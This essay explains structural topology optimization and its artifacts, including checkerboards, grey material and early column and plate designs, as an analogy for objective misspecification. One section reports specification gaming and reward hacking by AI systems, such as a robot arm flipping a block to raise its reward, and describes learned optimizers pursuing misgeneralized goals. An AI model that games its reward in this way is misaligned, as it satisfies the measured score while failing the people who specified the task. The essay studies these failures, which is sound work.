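# Topology optimization artifacts and what they teach about objective misspecification

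## How a structural optimizer works and how its objective can be wrong

Topology optimization is a computer method for deciding where in a given space a structure should have material. An engineer specifies the space, the forces that will act on the part, the supports that hold it and the amount of material available. The program searches for the layout with the best score, which is usually a measure of stiffness. Mirzendehdel and Suresh (2026), in *STORX*, date the field's formal beginning to 1988, when Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi published a way of treating layout as the distribution of a material with adjustable properties. Sigmund and Petersson noted in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998) that the method had been applied to many industrial problems.

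Some layouts the optimizer returns score very well but are useless. Usually the search has worked but the score is wrong, because it leaves out something the engineer cares about or the program miscalculates it. Martins and Ning, in the textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022), use the old phrase "right answer to the wrong question". Objective misspecification is any gap between what the designer wants and what the optimizer's score measures. An artifact is a feature of the finished design that either raises the score without serving the engineer's purpose or exists only because of how the program calculates.

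People who train AI systems to maximize a score have had the same problem. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 cases in which a system satisfied its stated objective without achieving the intended outcome.

### The standard problem

*A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab* (Sigmund, 2001) prints in full a short teaching program whose default example is a beam supported at each end with a weight in the middle. The two halves of the beam mirror each other, so the program models only one of them, as a grid of 60 by 20 squares. The optimizer chooses only the density of each of the 1,200 squares, from almost 0 (void) to 1 (solid), and in this example the densities must average one half.

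The score is compliance, the work that the loads do on the structure as it gives way under them. For a single force, compliance is the force times the distance that its point of application moves, so low compliance means a stiff structure. (Strictly the work is half that product. Papers in the field often drop the half, since a constant factor cannot change which design wins.) In Sigmund's notation the problem reads:

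$$\min_x \; c(x)=U^TKU=\sum_{e=1}^{N}(x_e)^p\,u_e^Tk_0u_e$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V(x)/V_0=f,\qquad KU=F,\qquad 0<x_{\min}\le x_e\le 1$$

Here $x_e$ is the density of element $e$, $F$ lists the forces, $U$ lists the resulting movements, and $K$ is the stiffness matrix that links the two. For a single element, $u_e$ lists the movements and $k_0$ is the stiffness when solid. Material may fill at most a fraction $f$ of the space. The power $p$, typically 3, makes half-dense material provide little stiffness for the amount of material used, and the minimum density keeps the equations solvable where the beam has holes.

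Anything the engineer wants from the beam has to appear in those two lines. They contain no term for strength, buckling, vibration or manufacturing cost, and no force other than $F$.

### From a layout to a score, and back to a better layout

The program approximates compliance with a finite element model because no formula gives the compliance of an arbitrary shape full of holes. Following the steps that Mirzendehdel and Suresh set out for students, it divides the body into small square elements. It assumes that the material inside each square moves in a simple pattern determined completely by the movements of the four corners. Each corner can move in two directions, so an 8-by-8 table of numbers describes how a square resists being deformed. The program scales each table by the element's density raised to the power $p$ and adds the scaled tables into the large matrix $K$. Sigmund's half-beam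 has 2,562 corner movements, including a few that the supports prevent. The program finds the rest by solving an equal number of linear equations, $KU=F$, then uses them to calculate the compliance and, if needed, the stresses.

The computed result depends slightly on how the program divides the body into a mesh. Mirzendehdel and Suresh analysed a small gripper under a 10-newton load with two meshes, one of triangles and one of squares. The largest movement was 1.00 and 1.05 micrometres, and the peak stress was 6.87 and 6.31 megapascals. An engineer checking one finished design can tolerate a difference of 5 or 8%, but it matters more when a program compares a long series of designs and keeps the one with the best computed value.

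To improve the layout the optimizer needs to know how compliance would change if one element became slightly denser. It could try each element in turn, at the price of 1,200 fresh solutions. Calculus makes that unnecessary. The forces stay the same, so a small change $dK$ in stiffness must produce a change in movement that satisfies $K\,dU=-dK\,U$, and the change in compliance is then $F^TdU=-U^TdK\,U$. Everything on the right-hand side is already in memory. For a single element the gradient is

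$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_e}=-p\,(x_e)^{p-1}\,u_e^Tk_0u_e.$$

The last factor measures how much the element strains, so adding material helps most where the beam deforms most. The expression is never positive, which means that in this model extra material cannot make the beam less stiff. Without the limit on material, the best design would therefore be a solid block.

The program starts with the same density everywhere. On each pass through its main loop, it solves for the movements, computes the gradients and averages them over neighbouring elements, a step called a filter. It then raises the density where the benefit per unit of material exceeds a common threshold and lowers it elsewhere. A simple search sets the threshold so that the total amount of material matches the required amount. Sigmund stops the loop when no density changes by more than 1%.

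Gradients make problems of this size practical. In a comparison that Martins and Ning plot in *Engineering Design Optimization*, adding design variables increased the number of evaluations from 67 to 206 for a gradient-based search and from 103 to over 32,000 for a gradient-free search.

### Two bars, worked by hand

The smallest structure that shows what can go wrong has two bars, one upright and one horizontal, that meet at a joint. A hinge connects each bar's far end to a fixed support. The upright bar carries a vertical load of size 1. The horizontal bar would carry any sideways load, but there is none. Their cross-sectional areas $A_1$ and $A_2$ must add up to 1, and in suitable units a bar's stiffness equals its area. The joint therefore sinks by $1/A_1$, and the compliance is also $1/A_1$.

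Under that load alone, the horizontal bar does not reduce compliance. The gradient with respect to $A_2$ is zero whatever the layout, so the optimizer moves material out of that bar until $A_1=1$ and $A_2=0$. The compliance is then 1, the lowest value possible, and the calculation is correct. But the remaining structure is a pole standing on a hinge, and any sideways push knocks it over.

Now suppose the engineer adds a sideways load of relative size $e$ and scores the design on the sum of the two compliances, which is how Sigmund's program handles several load cases:

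$$\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{e^2}{A_2},\qquad A_1+A_2=1.$$

At the best design, adding a small amount of material to either bar must improve the objective equally, so $1/A_1^2=e^2/A_2^2$, or $A_2=eA_1$. For $e=0.1$, the areas are 0.909 and 0.091. The vertical compliance is $1+e=1.1$, a rise of 10%, and the structure now stands up.

The guess about $e$ does not have to be good. If the true sideways load turns out to be 0.3, the design made for 0.1 has a total compliance of 2.09, which is 24% higher than the 1.69 of a design made for 0.3. A design made without any sideways load would fail under it.

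Real trusses, which are frameworks of bars joined at nodes, behave the same way. Yonekura and Kanno (2009), in *Global Optimization of Robust Truss Topology via Mixed Integer Semidefinite Programming*, minimized compliance for a 22-bar truss under one load. The joints of the optimal truss could move in ten independent ways, but its bars resisted only nine, so it was unstable. Yonekura and Kanno attributed the instability to considering only the nominal load.

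Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, measured how much compliance increased when they corrected an unstable design. Their first example, a truss with six nodes, had a compliance of 16.000 but was "completely unstable", because an end bar could swing freely about its joint. They then required stiffness against loads a tenth as large in every other direction. The new design had three extra bars, which held about 3.5% of the material, and its compliance under the original load was 16.148, an increase of 0.9%.

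That is far below the 10% of the two-bar sum, mostly because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski scored each truss on the worst load in a family, which requires a thinner spare bar. Under the same rule, with loads ranging over an ellipse of half-axes 1 and $e$, the two-bar optimum becomes $A_2=e^2A_1$, and the penalty for $e=0.1$ drops to 1%.

In a larger example, a bracket whose bars were chosen from some 2,000 candidates, a stray force of 0.5% of the design load produced more than 8.4 times the compliance that the design load did. Compliance grows with the square of the force, so this truss was over 300,000 times softer against the stray force than against the intended one. Making the truss robust to stray forces raised its compliance under the design load by only 0.24%. But when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski began from several separate load cases instead of one, robustness against further loads raised the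 worst compliance on the original cases by between 9 and 56%.

### Three ways for an objective to fail

The missing sideways load is an omitted requirement, something the designer wants that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. *Engineering Design Optimization* gives a simpler example, in which a program minimizes weight with no lower limit on thickness. The program produces negative thicknesses because they have negative weight in the formula.

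In an evaluation error, the objective is right on paper, but the program computes or measures it wrongly. Suppose the upright bar has an alternative made of poorer material that is 4% less stiff for the same area, but the software rates it 1% stiffer. Because the search selects for overrated options, this small error is enough to make the optimizer put all the vertical material into the worse bar. The best-known structural example is the checkerboard, a pattern of alternating solid and empty elements. Sigmund and Petersson trace it to bad numerical modelling that overestimates the pattern's stiffness.

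Other problems are ill-posed because they have no best solution. Sigmund and Petersson explain that if every point of the space must be either solid or empty, one can generally improve a design by cutting more and smaller holes while keeping the total volume the same. This process can be repeated forever, so there is no optimum, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. In practice, the mesh limits how small the holes can get, so the program's result depends on the mesh.

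The categories overlap somewhat. For example, an engineer who gets endless fine detail could fairly say that the omitted requirement was a minimum thickness. The categories are still worth separating because better calculation affects each one differently. A more accurate model removes an evaluation error but doesn't fix an omitted requirement, since the exact compliance under one load contains no information about another. A finer mesh makes an ill-posed problem worse because it allows more holes.

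### Reward, policy and training

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a reward is a number that scores what the system has just done. Designers often can't compute what they want directly, so they choose a proxy reward, a score they can compute and hope will track it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. In structural terms, this is an omitted requirement, because the reward did not specify which way up the block should be or where.

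The policy is the rule the system has learned for choosing an action in each situation. In a neural network, the rule lies in the weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, and no programmer writes it out. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) stress in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training has ended, the policy's actions no longer depend on the training objective.

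Training searches for weights that earn a high reward. The system repeatedly acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Much of this takes place in simulators, which can be wrong just as a finite element model can. One simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this gait to a bug in the simulator, which makes it an evaluation error.

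No published work appears to set the two fields side by side at length, so the correspondence between them is an inference from two separate literatures:

| Structural design | Training an AI system |
|---|---|
| Optimizer that adjusts densities | Training algorithm that adjusts weights |
| Finished structure | Policy |
| Compliance | Proxy reward |
| Finite element model | Simulator, test suite or human rater that produces the reward |
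| Load cases | Situations that occur in training |

A structural optimizer is more like the process that trains an AI system than the system itself, even though the system also seems to search for loopholes. In the Lego case, the search happened during training and produced the policy.

The analogy between a policy and a structure has one large limit, which is that a policy can be a learned optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't do this, although a person searched for a shape that would keep water in. A beam doesn't either. It settles into the shape of least energy under a load, but it doesn't represent that energy or compare alternatives. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence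 suggesting that an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, does search internally. Its internal state contains what look like plans for the squares of the board, and the agent sometimes seems to consider variations on them.

A learned optimizer can also go wrong when the reward is complete and correctly measured. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn the goal of reaching doors or the goal of reaching red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture. A beam cannot fail in this way, because it pursues no goal and can only bend or break under a load that nobody foresaw.

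## Before 1988: columns that buckled early and plates that grew endless ribs

Structural optimization is much older than the density method. Its early literature has a clear example of each kind of failure: an evaluation error in a column, an omitted requirement in thin-walled struts, and an ill-posed problem in plates.

### The strongest column

A slender column usually fails by buckling, bowing sideways at a load well below the one that would crush its material. The problem of how to taper a column of fixed length and volume to maximize its buckling load goes back to Lagrange. In the most studied version, both ends are clamped so that they can't move sideways or turn. Cox and Overton (1992) give the problem's history in *On the Optimal Design of Columns Against Buckling*.

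Let the length, the volume and the stiffness of the material all equal 1 in suitable units. If $A(x)$ is the cross-sectional area at height $x$ and $u(x)$ is the sideways movement, the buckling load is

$$\lambda=\min_u\frac{\int_0^1 A^2\,(u'')^2\,dx}{\int_0^1 (u')^2\,dx},\qquad \int_0^1 A\,dx=1.$$

The upper integral measures the energy needed to bend the column into the shape $u$, and the lower one measures how far the load then sinks. The column buckles in the shape with the lowest ratio, which is its first buckling mode.

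For a uniform column this mode is a single bulge, $u=1-\cos 2\pi x$, and the buckling load is $4\pi^2$, or 39.48. The bulge has no curvature at $x=1/4$ and $x=3/4$, so material at those two heights adds nothing to the buckling load. An optimizer that accounts for only this mode will remove material there, just as it emptied the idle bar in the two-bar example.

In 1962, Iradj Tadjbakhsh and Joseph Keller applied this reasoning, assuming that the best column would still buckle in one bulge. The benefit of a little extra area at height $x$ is proportional to $A(u'')^2$, and at the best design it has to be the same everywhere. Since the bending moment is $A^2u''$, the area must be proportional to the two-thirds power of the moment, which is zero at the quarter points. Their column has an area of 4/3 at the ends and in the middle, and no area at $x=1/4$ and $x=3/4$. They claimed a load of $16\pi^2/3$,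 or 52.64, a third more than the uniform column carries.

The column has no material at two heights, so it is three pieces joined by hinges. Rasmussen and Olhoff (1977), in *On single and bimodal optimum buckling loads of clamped columns*, recognized that a column can have two buckling modes at the same lowest load, which the 1962 derivation had not allowed for. They put the true buckling load of the 1962 column at 30.51 and observed that its end pieces bend while the middle piece moves rigidly.

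A hand calculation shows why the column is weaker than claimed. Suppose the two hinges move one unit in opposite directions, so that the middle piece tilts, and each end piece bends as a free-standing post would. For the 1962 areas, the upper integral is $6\pi^4$, or 584.5. The end pieces contribute $9\pi^2/8$, or 11.1, to the lower integral, and the tilted middle contributes 8. The ratio is 30.6, so the column cannot carry more than that. If both hinges move the same way instead, the middle stays upright, the 8 disappears and the ratio is 52.64. This is exactly the load that Tadjbakhsh and Keller claimed, but the column buckles in a different mode at a lower load.

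Rasmussen and Olhoff then maximized the lower of the two loads. When two modes $u$ and $v$ tie, moving material may help one and hurt the other, so the condition for the best design combines both:

$$A\left[t\,(u'')^2+(1-t)\,(v'')^2\right]=1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Their column has some material at every height, because the second buckling mode bends it where the first does not. It carries only 0.5% less than the 1962 column was supposed to carry.

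| Clamped column | Buckling load | Compared with uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 39.48 | |
| 1962 design, as claimed | 52.64 | +33.3% |
| 1962 design, recomputed in 1977 | 30.51 | −22.7% |
| Two-mode design of 1977 | 52.36 | +32.6% |

The correction took 15 years to settle. Rasmussen and Olhoff had not explained how they got 30.51, and the vanishing area makes the calculation awkward. Anyone who trusted the 1962 figure could still say that the older column was stronger, and Cox and Overton list papers from 1986 and 1988 whose writers remained unconvinced. Masur and Seiranian each solved a slightly more general pair of two-mode equations and got 52.3564 and 52.3565. Cox and Overton, whose program reached 52.355, finally proved that a best column exists, that at most two modes can share its lowest load, and that it must satisfy the more general two-mode condition.

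However, an appendix to their paper wrongly states that the 1962 column buckles at no more than $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29. That is the load of the best free-standing post of length 1, but the end pieces are only a quarter as long. With the same average area, a post of that length carries 16 times the load, or 52.64. The tilting mode still proves that the 1962 column is weak. The tilt can at most double the lower integral, so the true load is at least half of 52.64, or 26.3. This rules out 3.29 but is consistent with the figure of 30.51, which lies between the two bounds.

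This was an evaluation error, because Tadjbakhsh and Keller computed the buckling load for only one kind of buckled shape. They assumed the column would buckle that way first, which was true of the uniform column they started from, where the next mode, an S-shape, needs a load of 80.8. The optimization made the assumption false by removing the material that had resisted the S-shape. In Cox and Overton's calculations, the two modes occur at the same load once the column's cross-section is allowed to fall below about 0.28 of its average area. Checking the starting design would therefore not have revealed the error. A new calculation on the finished design exposed it, because that calculation didn't assume how the column would buckle.

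The 1962 column problem also omits a requirement. The whole load passes through a section of zero area at each of the two hinges, so the stress there is infinite, but the buckling formula has no term for crushing. Adali and Cagdas (2007) optimized clamped columns with a limit on the maximum stress.

### Making every failure arrive at the same load

The corrected column has two modes that buckle at the same load, which designers of light structures long regarded as a sign of efficiency. A thin-walled strut can bow as a whole, or its walls can wrinkle locally while its axis stays straight. If the walls would wrinkle only at a far higher load than the strut would bow, they are thicker than necessary. The designer can make them thinner and set them farther apart, which raises the overall buckling load and lowers the local one. By this reasoning, the strut uses its material best when the two loads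 are equal.

That holds for a perfectly straight strut with perfectly flat walls. Warner Koiter's 1945 doctoral thesis gave a theory of how small errors in shape reduce the load a structure can carry. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) cites two later books on elastic stability by Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt for the warning that optimization can make a structure severely sensitive to such errors. The paper calls it "naive" to optimize against the buckling load of the perfect structure alone.

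A teaching slide titled *interaction of local and general buckling* describes the mechanism. A slightly crooked strut begins to bend as soon as any load acts on it. The bending adds compression on the inner side, so the wall there wrinkles early. A wrinkled wall resists further compression less, so the whole strut loses stiffness and buckles at a lower load. A large margin against wrinkling in the walls would prevent this, but the optimization has removed that margin.

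The classic analysis is van der Neut's *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members* (1969), which models the strut as two load-carrying flanges held apart by rigid webs. Shen and Wadee (2017) summarize the result in *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling*. When the overall and local buckling loads are nearly equal, imperfections cause a significant loss of capacity and the failure may be explosive, even though each mode alone is stable or neutral after buckling.

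Shen and Wadee also report that Maquoi and Massonnet computed the collapse load of square box columns of constant weight while varying the ratio of the two buckling loads. With realistic imperfections, the collapse load changed very little around the point where the buckling loads are equal, so a designer who made them equal could not reach the ideal load. Koiter and Pignataro confirmed that stiffened plates are sensitive to imperfections but thought that the classical formulas perhaps overstated this sensitivity for all but vanishingly small imperfections.

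The model that Kouhia and colleagues use is simple enough to follow with numbers. It represents a square cantilever column by a rigid bar on a rotational spring, and the spring gives way gradually as the material yields. The designer chooses the width and the grade of material, and the cost is proportional to the yield strength times the volume. The naive optimum makes the buckling load and the crushing load both equal to the design load. (The tie here is between buckling and yielding, rather than between two buckling modes, but the effect on an imperfect column is similar.)

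For a column ten times as tall as it is wide, the naive optimum has a yield strength of 1/400 of the material's elastic modulus. Suppose the builder sets it out of plumb by a small angle $\theta_0$, in radians. In the simpler version of the model, the load it supports when leaning at an angle $\theta$, as a fraction of the design load, is

$$\lambda(\theta)=\frac{\tanh\big(40(\theta-\theta_0)\big)}{40\sin\theta}.$$

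As the column leans over, the load it can carry rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is 97% of the design load with a tilt of 0.0001, 86% with a tilt of 0.001 (one millimetre per metre of height), and 67% with a tilt of 0.005.

For small tilts the fraction lost is about $(60\,\theta_0)^{2/3}$, with Koiter's exponent of 2/3. Because the exponent is less than 1, the loss climbs steeply from zero, and reducing the tilt to an eighth only reduces the loss to a quarter. At a tilt of 0.005 the formula predicts a loss of 45%, while the full curve gives 33%. This is the kind of overstatement Koiter and Pignataro had in mind.

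The column's compression also uses up some of its bending strength, which the simpler version ignores. With that effect included, the naive design carries only 50% of the design load at a tilt of 0.005. A column 20% wider, made of material 31% weaker, costs the same in this model and carries 67% at the same tilt. When Kouhia and colleagues minimized cost and sensitivity together, they always got the weakest permitted grade of material, and therefore a stockier column.

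The computed buckling load is correct for a perfect column, but the optimization problem omits the engineer's requirement that the column work as built. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found a similar failure in trusses that were hundreds of thousands of times softer against a stray force, though there the small departure was in the load rather than the shape. Checking every buckling mode was enough to expose the flaw in the 1962 column. It would not expose the flaw in a naive optimum, because the perfect structure meets the requirement in every mode. Finding that flaw requires adding an imperfection to the model or loading a real strut.

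In 1992 it was still an open question whether the corrected clamped column had this problem. Cox and Overton wanted to know how small material asymmetries would split its tied modes, but left that for later work.

### Frames and plates with no best design

A best design existed for the columns. In 1904 the Australian engineer Anthony Michell studied the lightest frames that could carry given loads without exceeding a permitted stress, but his solutions generally contained infinitely many bars, each infinitely thin.

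A standard example is a load $F$ midway between two supports that can only push upward, a distance $2r$ apart. One possible frame has an arched rim made of $n$ equal straight bars whose corners lie on a semicircle. Spokes run from the load to every corner of the rim and to both supports. If each bar is just thick enough to reach the permitted stress $\sigma$, adding up force times length over all the bars gives the volume of material:

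$$V_n=2n\tan\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right)\frac{Fr}{\sigma}.$$

A frame with two rim bars, which make a triangle with a hanger down the middle, needs 4.00 units of $Fr/\sigma$. Four rim bars need 3.31 and ten need 3.17. Adding more bars brings the total closer to $\pi$, or about 3.14, but no frame with a finite number of bars reaches it, so for any frame the designer proposes, there is a lighter one with more bars.

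Cheng and Niels Olhoff, who also worked on the column, ran into the same difficulty with solid plates. In *An investigation concerning optimal design of solid elastic plates* (1981), they varied the thickness of rectangular and ring-shaped plates to make them as stiff as possible for a fixed volume. The optimized plates developed ribs, and each finer mesh produced more ribs, and thinner ones.

Ribs can stiffen a plate without adding material because a plate's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness. Suppose a flat plate of thickness 1 and stiffness 1 is rearranged into parallel strips, half of them 1.5 thick and half 0.5 thick. For bending along the strips, the stiffnesses average to $(1.5^3+0.5^3)/2=1.75$, a gain of 75%. For bending across them, the thin strips bend most and the stiffness falls to 0.24, but this loss matters little where the plate bends mainly along the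 strips.

The ribs multiply because the thin strips between them also sag under the load on them. For an evenly spread load, this sag grows with the fourth power of the strip's width, so halving the width of every rib and gap cuts the sag to a sixteenth without changing the volume or the average stiffness along the ribs. The designer can repeat this step forever, and each repetition makes the plate a little stiffer.

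The limit of that process is a plate with no visible ribs that is stiff in one direction and soft in the other, like wood. No choice of thickness describes such a plate, because a solid plate of ordinary uniform material is equally stiff in both directions wherever its thickness varies smoothly. The permitted designs therefore get ever closer to one that is not permitted. Sigmund and Petersson call this a lack of closedness in the set of designs, and it is why the problem has no solution.

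Any one mesh generally has a best design, so Cheng and Olhoff's problem appeared only when the mesh changed. The clamped column, by contrast, has a real optimum, and its solution changed little as Cox and Overton refined their model. Going from 65 points to 1,025 raised the load from 52.149 to 52.355, and the last doubling changed the area by less than 0.006 at any point.

A design can change with the mesh even when an optimum exists. Sigmund and Petersson point out that under a straight pull, one thick bar performs exactly as well as several thin bars with the same total area. A finer mesh may then produce a different design that performs no better, whereas in the plates, finer ribs were strictly better.

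The plates also involve some evaluation error. The usual theory of thin plates assumes that the thickness changes only over distances much greater than the thickness itself. Ribs narrower than they are tall break that assumption, so the computed stiffness stops describing a real plate well before the ribs become infinitely thin. But a more accurate theory of bending would not, in general, supply a missing optimum. Michell's frames, which need no plate theory, also lack an optimum.

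Sigmund and Petersson object to stopping at a convenient mesh and tidying up the result. An engineer who does this, they write, "simply produces pictures that people want to see", without knowing what problem the pictures solve. They describe two ways of changing the problem itself so that it has a solution.

Restriction makes the set of designs smaller by limiting how much detail a design may contain. For a plate, the designer can cap the slope of the thickness. For a structure of solid and void, the designer can cap the total length of all the edges. Filters came into use for a similar purpose. With a suitable limit, a series of ever better designs cannot keep adding finer detail. It has to converge on a permitted design, so a best one exists. The answer now depends on a limit that somebody has to choose, but in Michell's example limiting the detail sacrifices little, since a frame with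 ten rim bars is within 1% of the unreachable minimum.

Relaxation enlarges the set of allowed designs to include the composites that the ever finer designs were approaching. Sigmund and Petersson report that when the objective is compliance, it is enough to admit materials built from layers within layers. A broader version allows every possible elastic material, and its optimum gives a useful bound on how stiff any structure of that volume could be. Relaxed designs are hard to make because they contain large regions of perforated or composite material, neither solid nor empty. Bendsøe and Kikuchi nevertheless chose relaxation in their 1988 paper, and treated each point of the structure as a material with microscopic holes.

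## 1988 to 1996: grey material and checkerboards

The microscopic holes of the 1988 method solved a practical problem as well as a mathematical one. If each of 1,200 elements must be either solid or empty, there are far more layouts than any search could try, and there are no gradients to guide the search because an element cannot become slightly more solid. But a hole can grow or shrink gradually. As Bendsøe explained in *Optimal shape design as a material distribution problem* (1989), a separate calculation called homogenization gives the stiffness of the perforated material for every hole size. The optimizer then chooses the hole size in each element and the angle of the pattern. Bendsøe saw the result as a rough layout, to be refined with older methods that move the boundaries of a known shape.

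### Grey material

Plots of these layouts show solid elements in black, empty ones in white and everything between in grey. Grey is often the best choice the optimizer has. Take a strip that hangs from a ceiling, and let its upper half carry a force of 2 and its lower half a force of 1. If stiffness is proportional to density, the compliance is

$$\frac{4}{\rho_1}+\frac{1}{\rho_2}.$$

There is enough material to fill three quarters of the strip, so $\rho_1+\rho_2=1.5$. The best design has $\rho_1=1$ and $\rho_2=0.5$. The lower half is grey because it carries less load.

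This answer is sensible for a sheet of varying thickness, where it means the lower half should be half as thick. Bendsøe noted that the sheet problem has solutions and behaves well in computation, but he called it unsatisfactory for finding two-dimensional shapes because it doesn't separate material from void. Rozvany (2008), in *A critical review of established methods of structural topology optimization*, adds that most of the optimized elements are grey when stiffness is proportional to density. A workshop that cuts the part from plate of a single thickness can't make these elements. The problem omits a requirement, because nothing in the objective or the constraints specifies that the workshop has only one material at one density.

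The tiny holes in the 1988 method reduce the amount of grey but don't eliminate it. Square holes reduce stiffness by a larger proportion than they reduce material, so half-dense elements provide less stiffness for their material than in the sheet problem. A stiffer microstructure makes grey elements more efficient again. In *Topology Design with Optimized, Self-Adaptive Materials*, Jog, Haber and Bendsøe used layered composites, which are as stiff as any composite can be. One of their designs, with 20% of the space filled, had a solid hub at the load, a rim-like arch, and between them a grey region that carried force only along the radius. They compared it to a bicycle wheel and suggested replacing the grey with spokes. Michell's frames have the same form. Jog and colleagues wrote that such solutions "require some interpretation before they can be manufactured", and they planned to penalize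 intermediate densities.

### Making grey a bad buy

Bendsøe had already tried a simpler method for comparison in his 1989 paper. It drops the holes and multiplies an element's stiffness by its density to the power $p$, as Sigmund's program does. At $p=3$, an element with half the material has one eighth of the stiffness. Rozvany and his colleagues later named this method SIMP, for solid isotropic microstructure (or material) with penalization.

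Divide the lower half of the hanging strip lengthwise into two columns, side by side, with densities $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. Their stiffnesses add, so relative to a solid strip of full width the total is

$$\tfrac12\left[\rho^p+(1-\rho)^p\right].$$

At $p=1$ this is one half however the optimizer divides the material. At $p=3$ it is one eighth for two grey columns and one half for one solid column beside an empty one. The optimizer therefore produces a solid strip of half the width, which a workshop can cut. That design's score is also correct, because the power law leaves densities of 0 and 1 unchanged.

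The penalty works only where the optimizer can move material between neighbouring elements. If the mesh has a single element across the strip, the best densities at $p=3$ are 0.88 and 0.62, so both halves are now grey.

Penalization can also make a search stop at a design that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. In the hanging strip, the left and right columns are equally good places for the material, and an even split between them is the worst design. A search that starts with slightly more material on the left ends on the left. This is harmless in the strip, but a large structure contains many such choices that are not equally good. At $p=1$ compliance is a convex function of the densities, which rules out this problem, but any $p$ above 1 removes the guarantee. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) cites a cantilever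 and a centrally loaded beam for which a search had found two local minima each.

Rozvany's group began each calculation at $p=1$ and raised the power in small steps, so that grey regions turned black and white locally without moving far from the convex optimum. Rozvany reports that the results agree with exact solutions where those exist, but there is no proof that they always will.

The power itself was at first arbitrary. Bendsøe used $p=4$ in 1989 and preferred the holes, because the power law gave results that depended heavily on the mesh and he could give intermediate densities no physical meaning. Bendsøe and Sigmund (1999), in *Material interpolation schemes in topology optimization*, found that real composites can often match the "artificial" law after all. The test is a pair of limits, named after Zvi Hashin and Shmuel Shtrikman, on how stiff a composite can be if it is equally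 stiff in all directions. For a flat sheet with holes, the upper limit at density $\rho$ is $\rho/(3-2\rho)$ of the solid stiffness. The cube law stays within it, since

$$\rho^3\le\frac{\rho}{3-2\rho}\quad\text{whenever}\quad \rho^2(3-2\rho)\le 1,$$

which holds for every density from 0 to 1. A power below 3 breaks the limit just below full density, where the limit has a slope of 3 and the power law a slope of $p$. In *Aspects of topology optimization and bone-remodelling schemes* (2003), Bendsøe gives 3 as the smallest possible power in two dimensions. It is enough for a material with a Poisson's ratio of 1/3, which measures how much a body narrows when stretched. He remarks that researchers model the stiffness of spongy bone with the same cube law.

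Rozvany and Ming Zhou justified the penalty differently. If the supplier sells one thickness of plate, any thinner region needs expensive machining, so the density in the formula can stand for cost instead of weight. Rozvany concedes that this replaces one objective with another. He also points out that penalties are standard in problems with yes-or-no variables and need no physical model.

On any of these readings, SIMP with $p=3$ underestimates the stiffness of half-dense material. It assigns such material one eighth of the solid stiffness, while the best composite that is equally stiff in all directions reaches one quarter, and plain layers pulled along their length reach one half. This deliberate error compensates for the omitted requirement that material be either solid or absent, and it affects only intermediate densities, which the finished design should not contain.

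SIMP took years to gain acceptance. Allaire, Cavallina and colleagues, in *The Homogenization Method for Topology Optimization of Structures*, still describe it as an over-simplified version of homogenization that "forgets about true composite materials". By Rozvany's account, Bendsøe's 1995 book gave SIMP one sentence, and the 2003 edition used almost nothing else for this class of problem. By 2008 Rozvany knew of only one commercial program without SIMP, Tosca. Tosca's manual now lists SIMP among five schemes on its page *Material Interpolation*, with a warning that another of the five has no penalty by default, so it would not give solid-and-void designs.

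### Patterns that looked like a discovery

Early users of both methods found checkerboard patches, in which solid elements touch only at their corners. Jog and colleagues show an example in a deep beam on two supports, loaded along its top edge. They modelled half of the beam with 320 four-node elements, and checkerboards developed.

Sigmund and Petersson recall that people once took checkerboard regions for some sort of optimal microstructure. The guess was reasonable because theory already favoured infinitely fine mixtures of solid and void, and a checkerboard is as fine a mixture as the mesh allows. Its computed compliance was also lower than that of the alternatives.

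Two studies showed that checkerboards were a numerical artifact. According to Sigmund and Petersson's summary, Alejandro Díaz and Sigmund (1995) calculated the stiffness of a checkerboard in a finite element model and found it artificially high compared with that of uniformly distributed material. Jog and Haber (1994), in *Stability of finite element models for distributed-parameter optimization and topology design*, a report whose journal version appeared in 1996, reached the same conclusion by a more general method and called the cause "numerical rather than physical".

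Jog and Haber treated the density and the movement of the structure as two unknown fields solved together. Engineers knew a similar problem from slow viscous flow, where the unknowns are pressure and velocity. If the pressure can vary in finer detail than the velocity can respond to, the computed pressure oscillates from one element to the next. Jog and colleagues found that the same elements are stable or unstable in both problems, though they warn that the equations differ and the theory does not carry over directly. With one density per element, four-node elements were unstable and eight-node elements were stable, but the eight-node elements became unstable when the density could vary inside them. A more accurate element is therefore not enough by itself, because stability depends on how much detail the design can contain compared with how much the model can resolve.

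### A checkerboard that conducts too well

The error takes less algebra to show in heat conduction than in elasticity, because each node has one temperature instead of two displacements. An example is a large checkerboard with conductivity 1 in the black squares and 0.001 in the white squares, modeled with one four-node element per square.

Suppose the temperature falls steadily from left to right. The heat passing through an element is then proportional to its conductivity, and the model assigns half of it to the upper nodes and half to the lower ones. Every node has one black and one white element on its left, and one of each on its right. As much heat therefore arrives at each node as leaves it, so the steady fall is the solution to the model's equations. The overall conductivity is the average of the black and white conductivities, 0.5005.

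Heat cannot do this in a real checkerboard, because it would reach the edge between a black and a white square at a rate of 1 and leave at a rate of 0.001. The black squares touch only at points, which have no width, so heat has to flow around the corners through the poor conductor.

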